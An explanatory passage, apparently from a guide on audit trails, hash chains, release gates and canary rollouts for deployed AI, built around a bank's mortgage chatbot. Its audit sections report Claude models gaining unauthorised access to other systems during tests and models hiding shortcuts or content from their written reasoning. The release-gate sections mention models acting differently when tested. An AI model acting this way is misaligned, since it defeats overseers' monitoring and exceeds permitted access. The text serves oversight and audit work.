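The two schemes mostly complement each other. The bank could learn from the minimum trace that its agent had entered an annual bonus as monthly pay and that a permission check had let the application through. It could then use the audit trail to find out who had approved that version of the agent and on what evidence, but only if both records use the same version numbers.

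Qi and colleagues also propose measuring the decision coverage rate, which is the fraction of an agent's actions that have a complete trace, and recommend setting a minimum for it before release. The minimum has to be very high for long tasks. If each action has a 99% chance of a complete trace, and gaps occur independently, a task with 50 actions has only a $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, chance of being fully traced. In practice, gaps probably cluster around crashes and timeouts, which an investigator would most want to see.

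The agent's summary of its plan deserves less trust than the record of its tool calls, because the model writes the summary itself. Qi and colleagues want important claims about compliance to be verifiable from logged evidence instead of the model's rationale. Google's training run supports this view, because the model increasingly took shortcuts that did not appear in its reasoning.

### A supplier that changes a model without notice

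If the supplier replaces its model on April 9 but keeps the old name, the bank's records for April 8 and April 10 will show the same model name, and an investigator will wrongly conclude that the model was the same on both days. Pinning a dated snapshot of the model prevents most such errors.

The bank can at least narrow down when a model changed by saving any version information the supplier returns with each reply and adding the results of its nightly test questions to the audit trail. If the answers change between Tuesday's test and Wednesday's, the bank can mark the model's version as uncertain from Tuesday onwards. An hourly check like the one by Chauvin and colleagues would reduce the gap between tests to an hour. The bank should record this gap openly, because a version number that may be wrong is worse than an entry marked as unknown.

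A supplier could help without handing over its model. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it publish signed references to its records, with version numbers and hashes of the relevant files. The bank would store these references alongside its own records, and an auditor could later check that the two match.

A signature confirms who published a reference, but not which model answered a particular request. A supplier could publish accurate references and still route some requests to another model by mistake, so the bank's contract should also require the supplier to give notice of changes.

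### An index that changes every hour

The sample index changed rarely, but a bank that updates rates and product rules throughout the day could have a new version every hour. Saving a full copy of a 50-gigabyte index each time would require about 438 terabytes of storage a year.

The bank can use less storage by saving one copy of the index each night and recording every addition, edit and deletion in between. To reconstruct the index for 11:32, it takes the previous night's copy and applies the changes made up to that time. It also needs the version and settings of the search software, because a new version may return different passages from the same documents.

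Some banks might save only the passages that the software retrieved for each answer. This takes much less space and shows which text the model received, but an investigator could not use it to identify what the search missed. If policy 31 had been absent from record 5, the investigator would have needed the reconstructed index to tell whether the policy was missing from the index that morning or the search had failed to find it.

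Qi and colleagues recommend using frozen copies of retrieved material for repeat tests, so that testers do not mistake a changed document for a changed model. The bank could also use its nightly copies for this.

### An agent with a memory

An agent that saves notes is harder to trace, because it changes part of its own configuration. Suppose the bank's agent reads a customer's payslip in March and saves a note that they earn £6,000 a month, without noticing that the figure includes an annual bonus. In September, the customer asks about a larger loan and the agent uses the note. The model, prompt and tools may all be working as the bank intended, and the income figure will be the only unusual thing in the September records.

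The bank therefore needs a record each time the agent writes, changes, reads or deletes a note. Each record should identify the document, message or tool result the note came from. An investigator can then trace September's estimate back to March's payslip and find any other answers that relied on the same note. The survey recommends quarantining contaminated memory entries after an incident. Without these records, the bank could do that only by wiping the whole memory.

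No employee approved the note about £6,000, although it is part of the agent's configuration. At best, someone approved a rule about what the agent may remember, for how long and from which sources. The bank should record that rule and its owner, and treat changes to the rule as seriously as changes to the prompt.

Privacy makes this harder. Qi and colleagues recommend that stored memories expire and that logs contain no more personal information than necessary. They acknowledge that redacted traces can make it harder to find the cause of a failure, and suggest giving investigators fuller access under strict controls. When the bank deletes a note, it could keep a record of the note's number, source type and deletion date. It would then know that a note had influenced an answer, though not what the note contained.

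### Training data too large to list

Developers train large language models on so much text that nobody could read a complete list of it. Public descriptions of this data are usually very general. Google's model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video, and describes the filtering in one sentence. Readers cannot tell from the card whether the model was trained on a particular website.

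A more useful record would describe the data by component. For each one, Ojewale and colleagues ask for the source, collection method and licence, as well as the rules for filtering and removing duplicates and the dataset version used in training. They cite OLMo, an open model whose developers published much of this. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asks for less in its transparency index. According to CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it asks developers for their five largest sources by volume, the names of their web crawlers and how website owners can opt out.

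Records by component are enough for many purposes. For example, a developer who learns that someone has planted malicious text in a public dataset can use them to find every model trained on the affected version. But an author who wants to know whether a particular book was in the data would need more detailed records.

The developer could keep a hash of every document. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for ten billion documents would need about 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Size is therefore not a good reason to have no list. Developers probably have stronger commercial and legal reasons for not publishing one. A hash identifies only exact copies, so the same book with different line breaks would not match.

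Even a complete list of the training documents would not show which ones led to a particular answer, since training blends the influence of all of them into the same weights. The bank can do little about the supplier's data except save the documentation it relied on, with the date. Its own fine-tuning data is much smaller, so it can reasonably list every transcript.

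## How an auditor uses and tests the records

The bank can trace a customer's answer back through its own records, but outsiders have little reason to believe the result until someone else has checked it. An audit is a systematic comparison of what an organisation does with a stated set of requirements, using evidence the auditor gathers and tests. For a deployed AI system, the auditor uses the records to find out whether the controls worked, and must also determine whether the records are reliable.

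### Who audits, and for whom

| Type | Who does it | Compared with | Access | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Staff from outside the team that built the system | The organisation's own rules and its legal duties | Usually broad | A report to managers or the board |
| Certification audit | A certification body, which the organisation pays | A published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents, interviews and samples | A certificate, or a refusal |
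| Regulator's inspection | A public authority | The law | Whatever the law lets it demand | Orders and fines |
| Outside evaluator's review | Independent specialists | Often the developer's own claims about risk | Whatever the developer agrees to share | A published opinion |

An organisation can use more than one of these for the same document. Anthropic published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with two reviews, one by its own staff and the other by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models.

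An outside evaluator's review often involves more judgement than the other types. Auditors need claims they can check, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Many of an auditor's questions about the mortgage chatbot would be easier to answer.

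### Was the live version the approved one?

One basic audit question is whether customers used the version the bank had tested and approved. The auditor should start with a random sample of conversations instead of the bank's list of approvals, because a version that nobody approved would not be on the list.

Suppose the sample includes the March 6 conversation from deployment B that led to the complaint about irregular income. The auditor compares the deployment's release record with the test record and the approval. All three list model 7 and prompt 18. The approval does not name the index, but it relies on the test record, which does. Neither the approval nor the test record mentions the temperature, the calculator or the filter.

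The auditor then checks the dates and conditions. The test, the approval and the release came in the right order, but the approval expired on March 17. If deployment B was still answering customers on March 18 without a new approval, the bank broke its own rule even though nothing in the system had changed.

So far the auditor has only compared the bank's records with one another. To test them against the system itself, the auditor can compute a checksum of the prompt file the server is using today and compare it with the checksum of the version the bank tested. The auditor can't do this for the weights, which stay on the supplier's servers.

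The auditor should report that the recorded model, prompt and index matched, but that the bank has no evidence that it tested the live temperature, calculator or filter. Answering only "yes" would omit this gap, which matters because a new version of the calculator could change every affordability estimate.

### A hash chain of three records

These comparisons are useful only if nobody has altered the records since March. Suppose the bank had released prompt 18 to all its customers, although the approval covered only 10%. An administrator could hide this by changing the approval on file to 100%.

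A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. Each record stores its own hash, the short code computed from its contents, and also the hash of the record before it. The software includes that earlier hash when it computes the new one. The demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues uses a standard method called SHA-256, which is too laborious to work through by hand. A much weaker toy version shows the principle:

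$$h_n=\text{the last three digits of }137\times(h_{n-1}+c_n)$$

Here $c_n$ is the number in record $n$, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous record's hash, and the chain starts from 0.

| Record | Number in it | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests passed for prompt 18 | 18 | 0 | 466 |
| 2. Approval for 10% of customers | 10 | 466 | 212 |
| 3. Release to 100% of customers | 100 | 212 | 744 |

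For record 2, 137 × (466 + 10) is 65,212, so the hash is 212. If the administrator changes the 10 to 100, the calculation becomes 137 × (466 + 100), or 77,542, and the hash should be 542. An auditor who repeats the calculation sees that the stored hash is still 212 and knows that something is wrong with record 2.

The administrator could change record 2's hash from 212 to 542, but record 3 would still list 212 as the previous hash. Correcting that entry changes the correct hash for record 3 from 744 to 954. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next record, so hiding a single edit means recalculating the hash of every later record.

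The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so the administrator could easily find a different false entry that gives the same code. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values and is designed to make such a search hopeless.

### Problems that an intact chain can hide

If the administrator deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match. Replaying the chain reveals a record missing from the middle, but it cannot reveal that the latest records are gone unless the auditor knows from another source what the last hash should be. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that replaying the chain lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

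The administrator can also rewrite the whole chain. If they put 100 in record 2 and recalculate the hashes as 542 and 954, the false version passes every check. A computer can do this quickly even for a very long file, so a hash chain gives little protection against the person who controls the file.

A chain also doesn't ensure that an entry is true. If a tester runs 40 of the 400 questions and records that all 400 passed, the chain will preserve that false entry just as it would a true one. The auditor should therefore ask for the raw answers and rerun some of the tests.

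An engineer might also change the prompt directly on the server, bypassing the release software and leaving no record of the change. To find gaps like this, the auditor needs information from outside the trail, such as the supplier's bill. If the supplier charged the bank for 1.2 million requests in March and the trail contains 1.1 million, the bank has to explain the missing 100,000.

### Signatures and a hash kept elsewhere

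Digital signatures make forgery harder. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a record, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. If only the head of mortgage lending holds the key for approvals, the administrator cannot forge a signed approval for 100% of customers. This protection fails if the administrator can also access that key. Signatures also do not stop anyone from deleting signed records.

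An auditor can detect deletion and rewriting if the bank gives the latest hash to someone outside its control. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping or transparency services. Suppose the bank sends the hash 744 to such a service on the evening of the release. The rewritten chain has 954 in that position and the shortened one stops at 212, so an auditor who gets 744 from the service will detect both changes. The service receives only a number, so it learns nothing about any customer.

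If a bank lodges a hash once a day, someone can alter new entries unnoticed for up to 24 hours, until the next deposit. The lodged hash also can't restore deleted records, so the bank needs a separate backup. Still, sending one short code a day takes almost no effort and fixes the chain's most serious weakness, so it seems a better first step than an elaborate system of signatures.

### Records that a search overlooks

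Even authentic records are of little use if the auditor examines an incomplete set. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some transcripts. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

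Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

The company had kept evidence of the fourth incident but missed it because it searched too narrow a set of records. An auditor should therefore work out independently which records ought to exist, rather than only sample from the organisation's list.

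Random sampling would do little to test the wider search. If an auditor read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag and found no incident, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.1%, but that could still leave up to about 472,000 transcripts with incidents. An auditor could better test the search by planting transcripts with known signs of internet access and counting how many the first stage catches. Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate how many others a search would miss.

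### Logging and privacy

An investigator would ideally have the full text of every conversation, but mortgage conversations can reveal people's debts, divorces and illnesses. A thief could steal the stored records, and curious staff could browse them. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users. EU data protection law also limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and in some cases lets people demand its deletion.

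The simplest protection is to delete conversations after a fixed period, but the bank then has no answer to later complaints.

Redaction removes sensitive details from a conversation but keeps the rest. In the complaint about irregular income, the missing warning mattered because of the customer's earnings. If software had blanked out every mention of income, the investigator might have seen nothing wrong with the reply.

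Storing only a hash protects more, but the investigator can then do no more than check a copy that the customer saved.

Hashes also give short entries little protection. If a field contains a monthly income in whole pounds below £20,000, a thief can compute the hashes of all 20,000 possibilities almost instantly and find the match. Mixing a secret value into the calculation prevents this, as long as the thief does not steal the secret too.

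If the chain holds only hashes and the conversations are in a separate store, the bank can delete a conversation when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. Deleting text from the chain itself would look like tampering, even when the deletion was lawful.

The customer whose privacy is at stake is often the person who later needs the record, so privacy and accountability conflict less than they seem to. This is a good reason to keep the text of mortgage advice for as long as the customer can complain about it, and to suspend deletion once a complaint arrives. Questions about branch opening hours can be deleted within weeks. Ojewale and colleagues also want access to the logs to be auditable, so that staff who read a customer's conversation leave a record of doing so.

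### Sequence and cause

Ojewale and colleagues concede that even a complete audit trail does not establish cause. Their second scenario illustrates this with a hospital system, where an assistant called NoteAssist drafts summaries and follow-up plans after patients' visits, and clinicians are responsible for checking them. Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results. In many of these cases, the clinician had used NoteAssist.

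The trail can show which version and template were live at each visit, and whether anyone changed the template before the delays began. Suppose it shows that clinicians used NoteAssist in 30 of 40 delayed cases. If they use it for three-quarters of all visits, 30 is the number to expect if the assistant made no difference. The investigators need to compare the rate of delays with and without it. Even if the rate is higher with it, the reason might only be that the busiest clinicians use it most.

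The trail still saves investigators a lot of work. If the delays began two weeks before the hospital changed the template, for example, investigators can rule out that change as the original cause.

### METR's review and the withheld evidence

The public often has to rely on an outside reviewer who has seen more than it has. For example, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is redacted. The report assesses, among other things, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that this risk was low for the company's models, and claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. It also describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models.

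METR reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will not hold for long, since each new model is more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

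The internal version contained examples that the public version left out, and after reading them METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Still, the redactions made the monitoring look better than it was, and outsiders know this only because METR disclosed it.

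Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text. Criticism published under these terms is fairly credible because the company could have stopped it, though praise would deserve more suspicion.

The bigger limitation is that METR based this review solely on Anthropic's internal report and described the work as "relatively lightweight". It assessed the company's argument without testing the underlying records, so it had little chance of finding an incident that the report omitted. METR had more evidence in some earlier reviews. It saw internal materials and interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude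 Opus 4.6, it received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that the public version left out.

The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, which readers then could not check, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. With this access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

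### When written reasoning leaves things out

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tests whether a model's written reasoning is still a good guide to what the model does. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

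One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps, with difficulty estimated by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated at about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

In another test, researchers explicitly told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Written reasoning is therefore becoming a less complete record, but it is still worth keeping. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes reviewing an agent's actions and reasoning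 as a typical way to monitor it.

A hash chain protects only what the model wrote, so it cannot help an auditor find an assumption the model left out. If the mortgage chatbot can estimate affordability without writing any steps, its reasoning may contain the final figure but not the income it assumed. The bank can avoid depending on that text by having the calculator produce every estimate, logging the calculator's inputs and result, and blocking any reply whose figure does not match the logged result. An auditor can then check the income used in each estimate.

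## Release gates and staged rollout

A release gate blocks a change until the evidence for it is good enough, which gives the bank a chance to find a gap in its tests before any customer does. An audit in June can also reveal the gap, but by then a customer has paid to survey a flat they cannot afford.

### The four parts of a gate

A release gate consists of:

- a defined change
- evidence that the organisation chose before it saw any results
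- a threshold that the evidence has to reach
- a person or automatic rule able to refuse

For the prompt that caused the complaint, the change under review would be prompt 18 and the model, index, temperature, calculator and filter released with it. The evidence would be the system's answers to 400 test questions, and the threshold might be that no answer omits a warning the bank's policy requires. The head of mortgage lending could refuse the release.

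If nobody has defined the change, an engineer can add a line to the prompt after the tests, and the results then describe a version that no customer will use. If the team picks its evidence after the tests, it will tend to show the ones that went well. Without a threshold, nobody knows whether 391 correct answers out of 400 are enough, and the team usually decides based on the launch date. Something like this happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the company gave good test scores more weight than the unease of expert testers. And if nobody can refuse a release, the bank's review meeting cannot stop it.

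A release gate's ability to block changes is the easiest part of it to fake. An auditor can check it by counting how often the gate has blocked a change and by submitting one that ought to fail. A run of 200 passes might reflect excellent engineering, but the auditor should still test the gate.

Jönsson and colleagues describe projects that move from proof of concept to a first usable product and then to rollout, with thresholds set in advance for each step. They call these thresholds provisional because an organisation learns a system's value only once people use it in real work. It is therefore reasonable to raise or lower a threshold between releases, but if the bank lowers one for a change that has just failed, it should record that as a waiver.

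A release gate checks every new version before customers receive it. Monitoring examines a version that customers already have, so it can only limit the damage, and a one-off certificate does not require a new check for each version.

### Which changes should pass through it

Teams readily test a new model, but they are more likely to approve a change to a prompt, filter or tool without testing it, although any of these can alter what customers get. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model because they were blocking too many harmless requests. For biologists, this probably mattered more than many model upgrades. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

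Giving an AI system a new tool can make its mistakes more harmful, even if its answers stay the same. If the bank lets its chatbot submit loan applications, a mistake about income will produce a false application instead of just a misleading sentence.

Wider access needs a gate too, even if the configuration stays the same. A chatbot that works for salaried app users may fail when the bank opens it to self-employed customers, because they ask different questions. For the most advanced models, the first group to consider is the developer's own staff. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting employees use it, according to *Section 1*, an online summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests). The company had not done this before, and wanted to check that the model would not damage its internal infrastructure.

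The retrieval index is harder to gate because it may change every hour, and the bank can't run 400 questions each time a rate changes. The bank could instead gate the update process. A script would reject any update that removes a required document, such as the policy on irregular income. New document sources or search software would go through the full gate.

The gate also has to test the parts together. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) gives an example from releasing firmware, the low-level software inside hardware, to tens of thousands of machines. One update lowered the power limit on each AI chip so a full rack would stay within its power budget. Every component test passed, but in the whole-system test, a standard training job ran 5% slower and failed its performance gate. The firmware engineers had expected and accepted the slowdown, but nobody had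 told the people who owned the gate. The team shipped the previous version instead and lost three days. The gate worked, but noting the expected slowdown in the release request would have avoided the delay.

Organisations have little guidance on which measurements to require for AI agents. To provide some, Qi and colleagues match types of use to metrics, which they found that none of seven comparable surveys did.

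### What clean tests can establish

Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ clean tests, set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The bank needs about 30,000 clean tests to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000. If that were the true rate, 30,000 tests would all come out clean only about 5% of the time.

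If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by $n$, so the bank would need about 47,000 tests with no other failures to support the same claim.

The bank ran 400 questions five times each before releasing prompt 18, and all 2,000 answers passed. Five runs of one question tend to pass or fail together, so it is safer to count 400 tests than 2,000. This puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.75% rather than 0.15%. On a service with a million requests a day, a rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 harmful answers a day. Every question involved a salaried applicant, so the tests put no bound on the failure rate for people with irregular incomes.

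Judging 30,000 answers takes far more effort than generating them. A person who needs two minutes for each would take 1,000 hours. Most organisations would use another model as the judge, which makes its own errors. If the judge detects only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to $6/n$ and the bank needs 60,000 tests.

### How real use breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that test questions resemble those of real customers, in the same proportions. They rarely do, because real customers misspell things, change their minds halfway through and ask about two mortgages at once. Even a random sample can include too few tests of an important group. If one customer in twenty has an irregular income, 30,000 random tests include about 1,500 of them, and the bound for that group is 0.2%, twenty times weaker than the overall bound.

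It also assumes that nobody is looking for failures. If only one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot reveal another customer's details, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time.

Test results hold after release only if the system remains unchanged and behaves as it did in testing. A supplier may change its serving software the week after the test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

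So $3/n$ is a best case. It is mainly useful for refuting claims such as that 500 clean tests make a system safe for a million people, since those tests still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 people in a million. The bank would find more faults by testing the cases it worries about. Three hundred clean conversations with invented freelancers and seasonal workers would put the failure rate for similar conversations below about 1%, and the first few would probably have exposed the missing warning.

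### Shadow running, canaries and stop rules

Real customers' questions are the best test questions, and shadow running lets the bank use them without exposing customers to the new version's mistakes. The software sends a copy of each question to the new version and stores the reply, while the customer sees only the old version's answer. Staff then compare the two. The bank pays for two answers to every question, and it has to disconnect the new version from tools that take real actions, or that version might submit a second loan application. The method also stops working after the first exchange, because the customer's next message responds to an answer the new version did not give.

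A canary release gives the new version to a small share of customers. Unlike shadow running, it can reveal what people do with an answer, including whether they complain. The bank widens the release in stages if the results are acceptable.

A stop rule specifies in advance which results would make a release unacceptable, and software can enforce it when nobody is at work. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) combines fixed limits with an AI agent that monitors the canary, the initial release to a small share of users. One limit bans releasing anything with a known critical security flaw. The agent compares error rates and delays with preset targets, then proposes widening, pausing or reversing the release. Separate policy software lets the agent reverse a canary by itself if its stated confidence exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, the software refers the decision to a person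 or blocks the reversal.

The agent gets more freedom as its record grows. To reach the highest of four levels, it needs a 95% success rate and no policy violations in 100 deployments. By the $3/n$ rule, that record is still compatible with violations in up to 3% of deployments, which is a lot for software that can release changes by itself. The sample code checks the agent's confidence before it checks the fixed limits, so a release that plainly breaches a limit could wait for a person because the agent was unsure. A bank should check the limits first. Baqar and colleagues report faster and more reliable releases in a case study of one web application, but the design is more useful than these results because some of the figures are simulated.

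### A million requests a day

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a new version causes harm in 1 of every 10,000. Reports of harm take three days to arrive, and the stop rule ends the release once the organisation has received reports of five harmful cases. For simplicity, assume that every case is reported and the release stops instantly.

If everyone gets the new version at once, it causes 100 harmful cases a day. The fifth happens after little more than an hour, but its report arrives three days later, when there have been about 305 cases. A canary with 1% of the traffic causes one case a day, so the fifth happens after five days and its report arrives on the eighth, when there have been about 8 cases.

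| | Harmful cases per day | Time until the fifth case | Total with three-day delay | Total with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 1.2 hours | 305 | 5 |
| 1% canary | 1 | 5 days | 8 | 5 |

If reports arrived instantly, both releases would stop at five cases and the canary would only take longer to get there. For an alarm after $k$ cases, a delay of $d$ days and $r$ harmful cases a day, the total is

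$$k+r\times d$$

The canary makes $r$ smaller, so it helps more when the organisation takes longer to detect a fault. A broken web page shows up within seconds, so a canary adds little protection if the software stops the release at once. It is much more useful against bad mortgage advice, which may surface only when an underwriter refuses the loan weeks later.

The canary has to last long enough for reports to arrive, however. By the end of a one-week canary, reports have arrived only for the first four days, or about four cases on average. The count would reach the five needed for an alarm in only 37% of such releases, so most of the time the organisation would see no alarm and expand the release. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the canary has to run for about twelve days. Adding a middle stage also reduces the number of cases. If the organisation goes from 1% to 10% and restarts the count,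 the rule stops the release after about 35 further cases, compared with about 305 if it goes straight to full release.

Underreporting is a bigger problem for the canary. If only one harmed customer in ten complains, it takes 50 cases to produce five reports. The full release then causes about 350 cases and the canary about 53, but the canary takes 53 days to set off the alarm, and few organisations would wait that long, so the bank should not rely on complaints alone. If staff read a sample of canary conversations each day, they can find the missing warning before anyone applies for a loan.

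### Comparison with the state before the change

In the example, the old version harmed nobody. If it also caused harm once in 10,000 requests, the alarm would eventually go off for any new version, even one that was no worse.

Vashishtha had a false alarm of this kind. A firmware rollout had been moving through a data centre's zones for six days when an automated check stopped it because too many machines in one zone had restarted badly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, on a hardware fault the team already knew about, and the restart only made it visible. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy beforehand, resumed the rollout and finished it nine days later. A team could also rewrite a check after it fires to excuse a real fault, but here evidence of the machines' condition before the update justified the change.

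The bank's equivalent is a control group. While 1% of customers use the new prompt, the bank keeps another randomly chosen 1% on the old one and compares the two groups over the same days. Comparing this week's canary with last month's average would be worse, because a change in interest rates could alter customers' questions and complaints.

Small canaries detect only large differences. Suppose the new version doubles the rate of harm, from 1 in 10,000 requests to 2 in 10,000. After ten days with 10,000 requests a day in each group, the bank would expect about 10 cases in the control group and 20 in the canary. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would still put at least 20 of the 30 cases in the canary about one time in twenty. The result would suggest that the new version is more harmful, but a manager who wants to proceed could dismiss it.

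Some faults appear only at full scale. Vashishtha notes that a release can pass on a pilot rack and still fail when hundreds of chips work together under load, so the team first runs each release for several days on dedicated test machines. Likewise, the bank's search software might handle a longer prompt for 1% of customers but time out when everyone has it, and the chatbot would then answer without the bank's policies. The bank can simulate a full day's traffic before it widens the release.

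### Emergency fixes

Release gates delay fixes as well as faulty releases. If the live version harms 100 people a day and the bank tests its fix on 1% of customers for twelve days, the other 99% will suffer almost 1,200 harmful cases in that time.

Two kinds of emergency action should need no new tests: switching a feature off, and rolling back to a version that has already passed the gate, provided the team knows the rollback works. Vashishtha's team tests the rollback before every release and does not ship an update that it cannot remove cleanly.

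A newly written fix is riskier, because people write it in a hurry and may not yet understand the fault. It should go through a shorter gate with the same four parts. The bank could prepare a set of perhaps fifty questions that covers every required warning, add several that reproduce the current failure, and have a second person approve the result. The approval should expire after a few days, by which time the fix should have either passed the full tests or been removed.

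Releasing an emergency fix without some of the usual evidence is a waiver, and the bank should count how often it happens. If a quarter of all releases are emergencies, engineers are using the emergency process to avoid the normal gate.

### Capability thresholds for the most advanced models

Developers of the most advanced models also gate releases based on what a model could help someone do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards or to holding the model back.

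Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It treats its recent top models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The result of this gate helps decide who gets which safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

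Before releasing Fable and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. Participants used the model on one of two research tasks, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and experts graded their reports. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 on the rare earths task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

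However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises AI companies, agrees with that conclusion. But he asks what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic has a defined model and plenty of evidence, but the weakest part of the gate is its threshold. Anthropic describes the threshold in words, so outsiders cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would have stopped the release.

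Anthropic also reworded the threshold in August 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, leaving out other routes to a novel weapon. He expects developers to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction since February. According to *Section 2*, from the same online summary as the account of the 24-hour review, it puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

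There is a decent argument for an overall assessment, since the danger depends on safeguards and access as well as ability, and a single test score can be badly wrong in either direction. But it also gives the company more room to reach the answer it wants and makes gradual change harder to notice. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Mowshowitz considered the November results another modest improvement. Comparing each version with the last is the right way to run a canary but a poor way to enforce a fixed threshold, because a series of small steps can cross it without any one of them looking large.

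Critics also object that the developer judges its own model. Anthropic sells the models it evaluates, and every delay helps its competitors. For Mythos 5.1, it let outsiders examine some risks before release, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of its judgement on biology. The company could reply that it publishes much of its evidence and that independent readers have so far tended to agree with its conclusions. That offers some reassurance about these decisions, but readers who see the evidence on release day cannot stop the release.

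An outside body with the power to block a model is not enough on its own either. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing the criteria it used. A better gate would combine passing scores set before testing begins with an independent body that can block the release.

### Grok in May and July 2025

The failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, show that a harmful change can reach the public even when the company has a review process. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from xAI itself.

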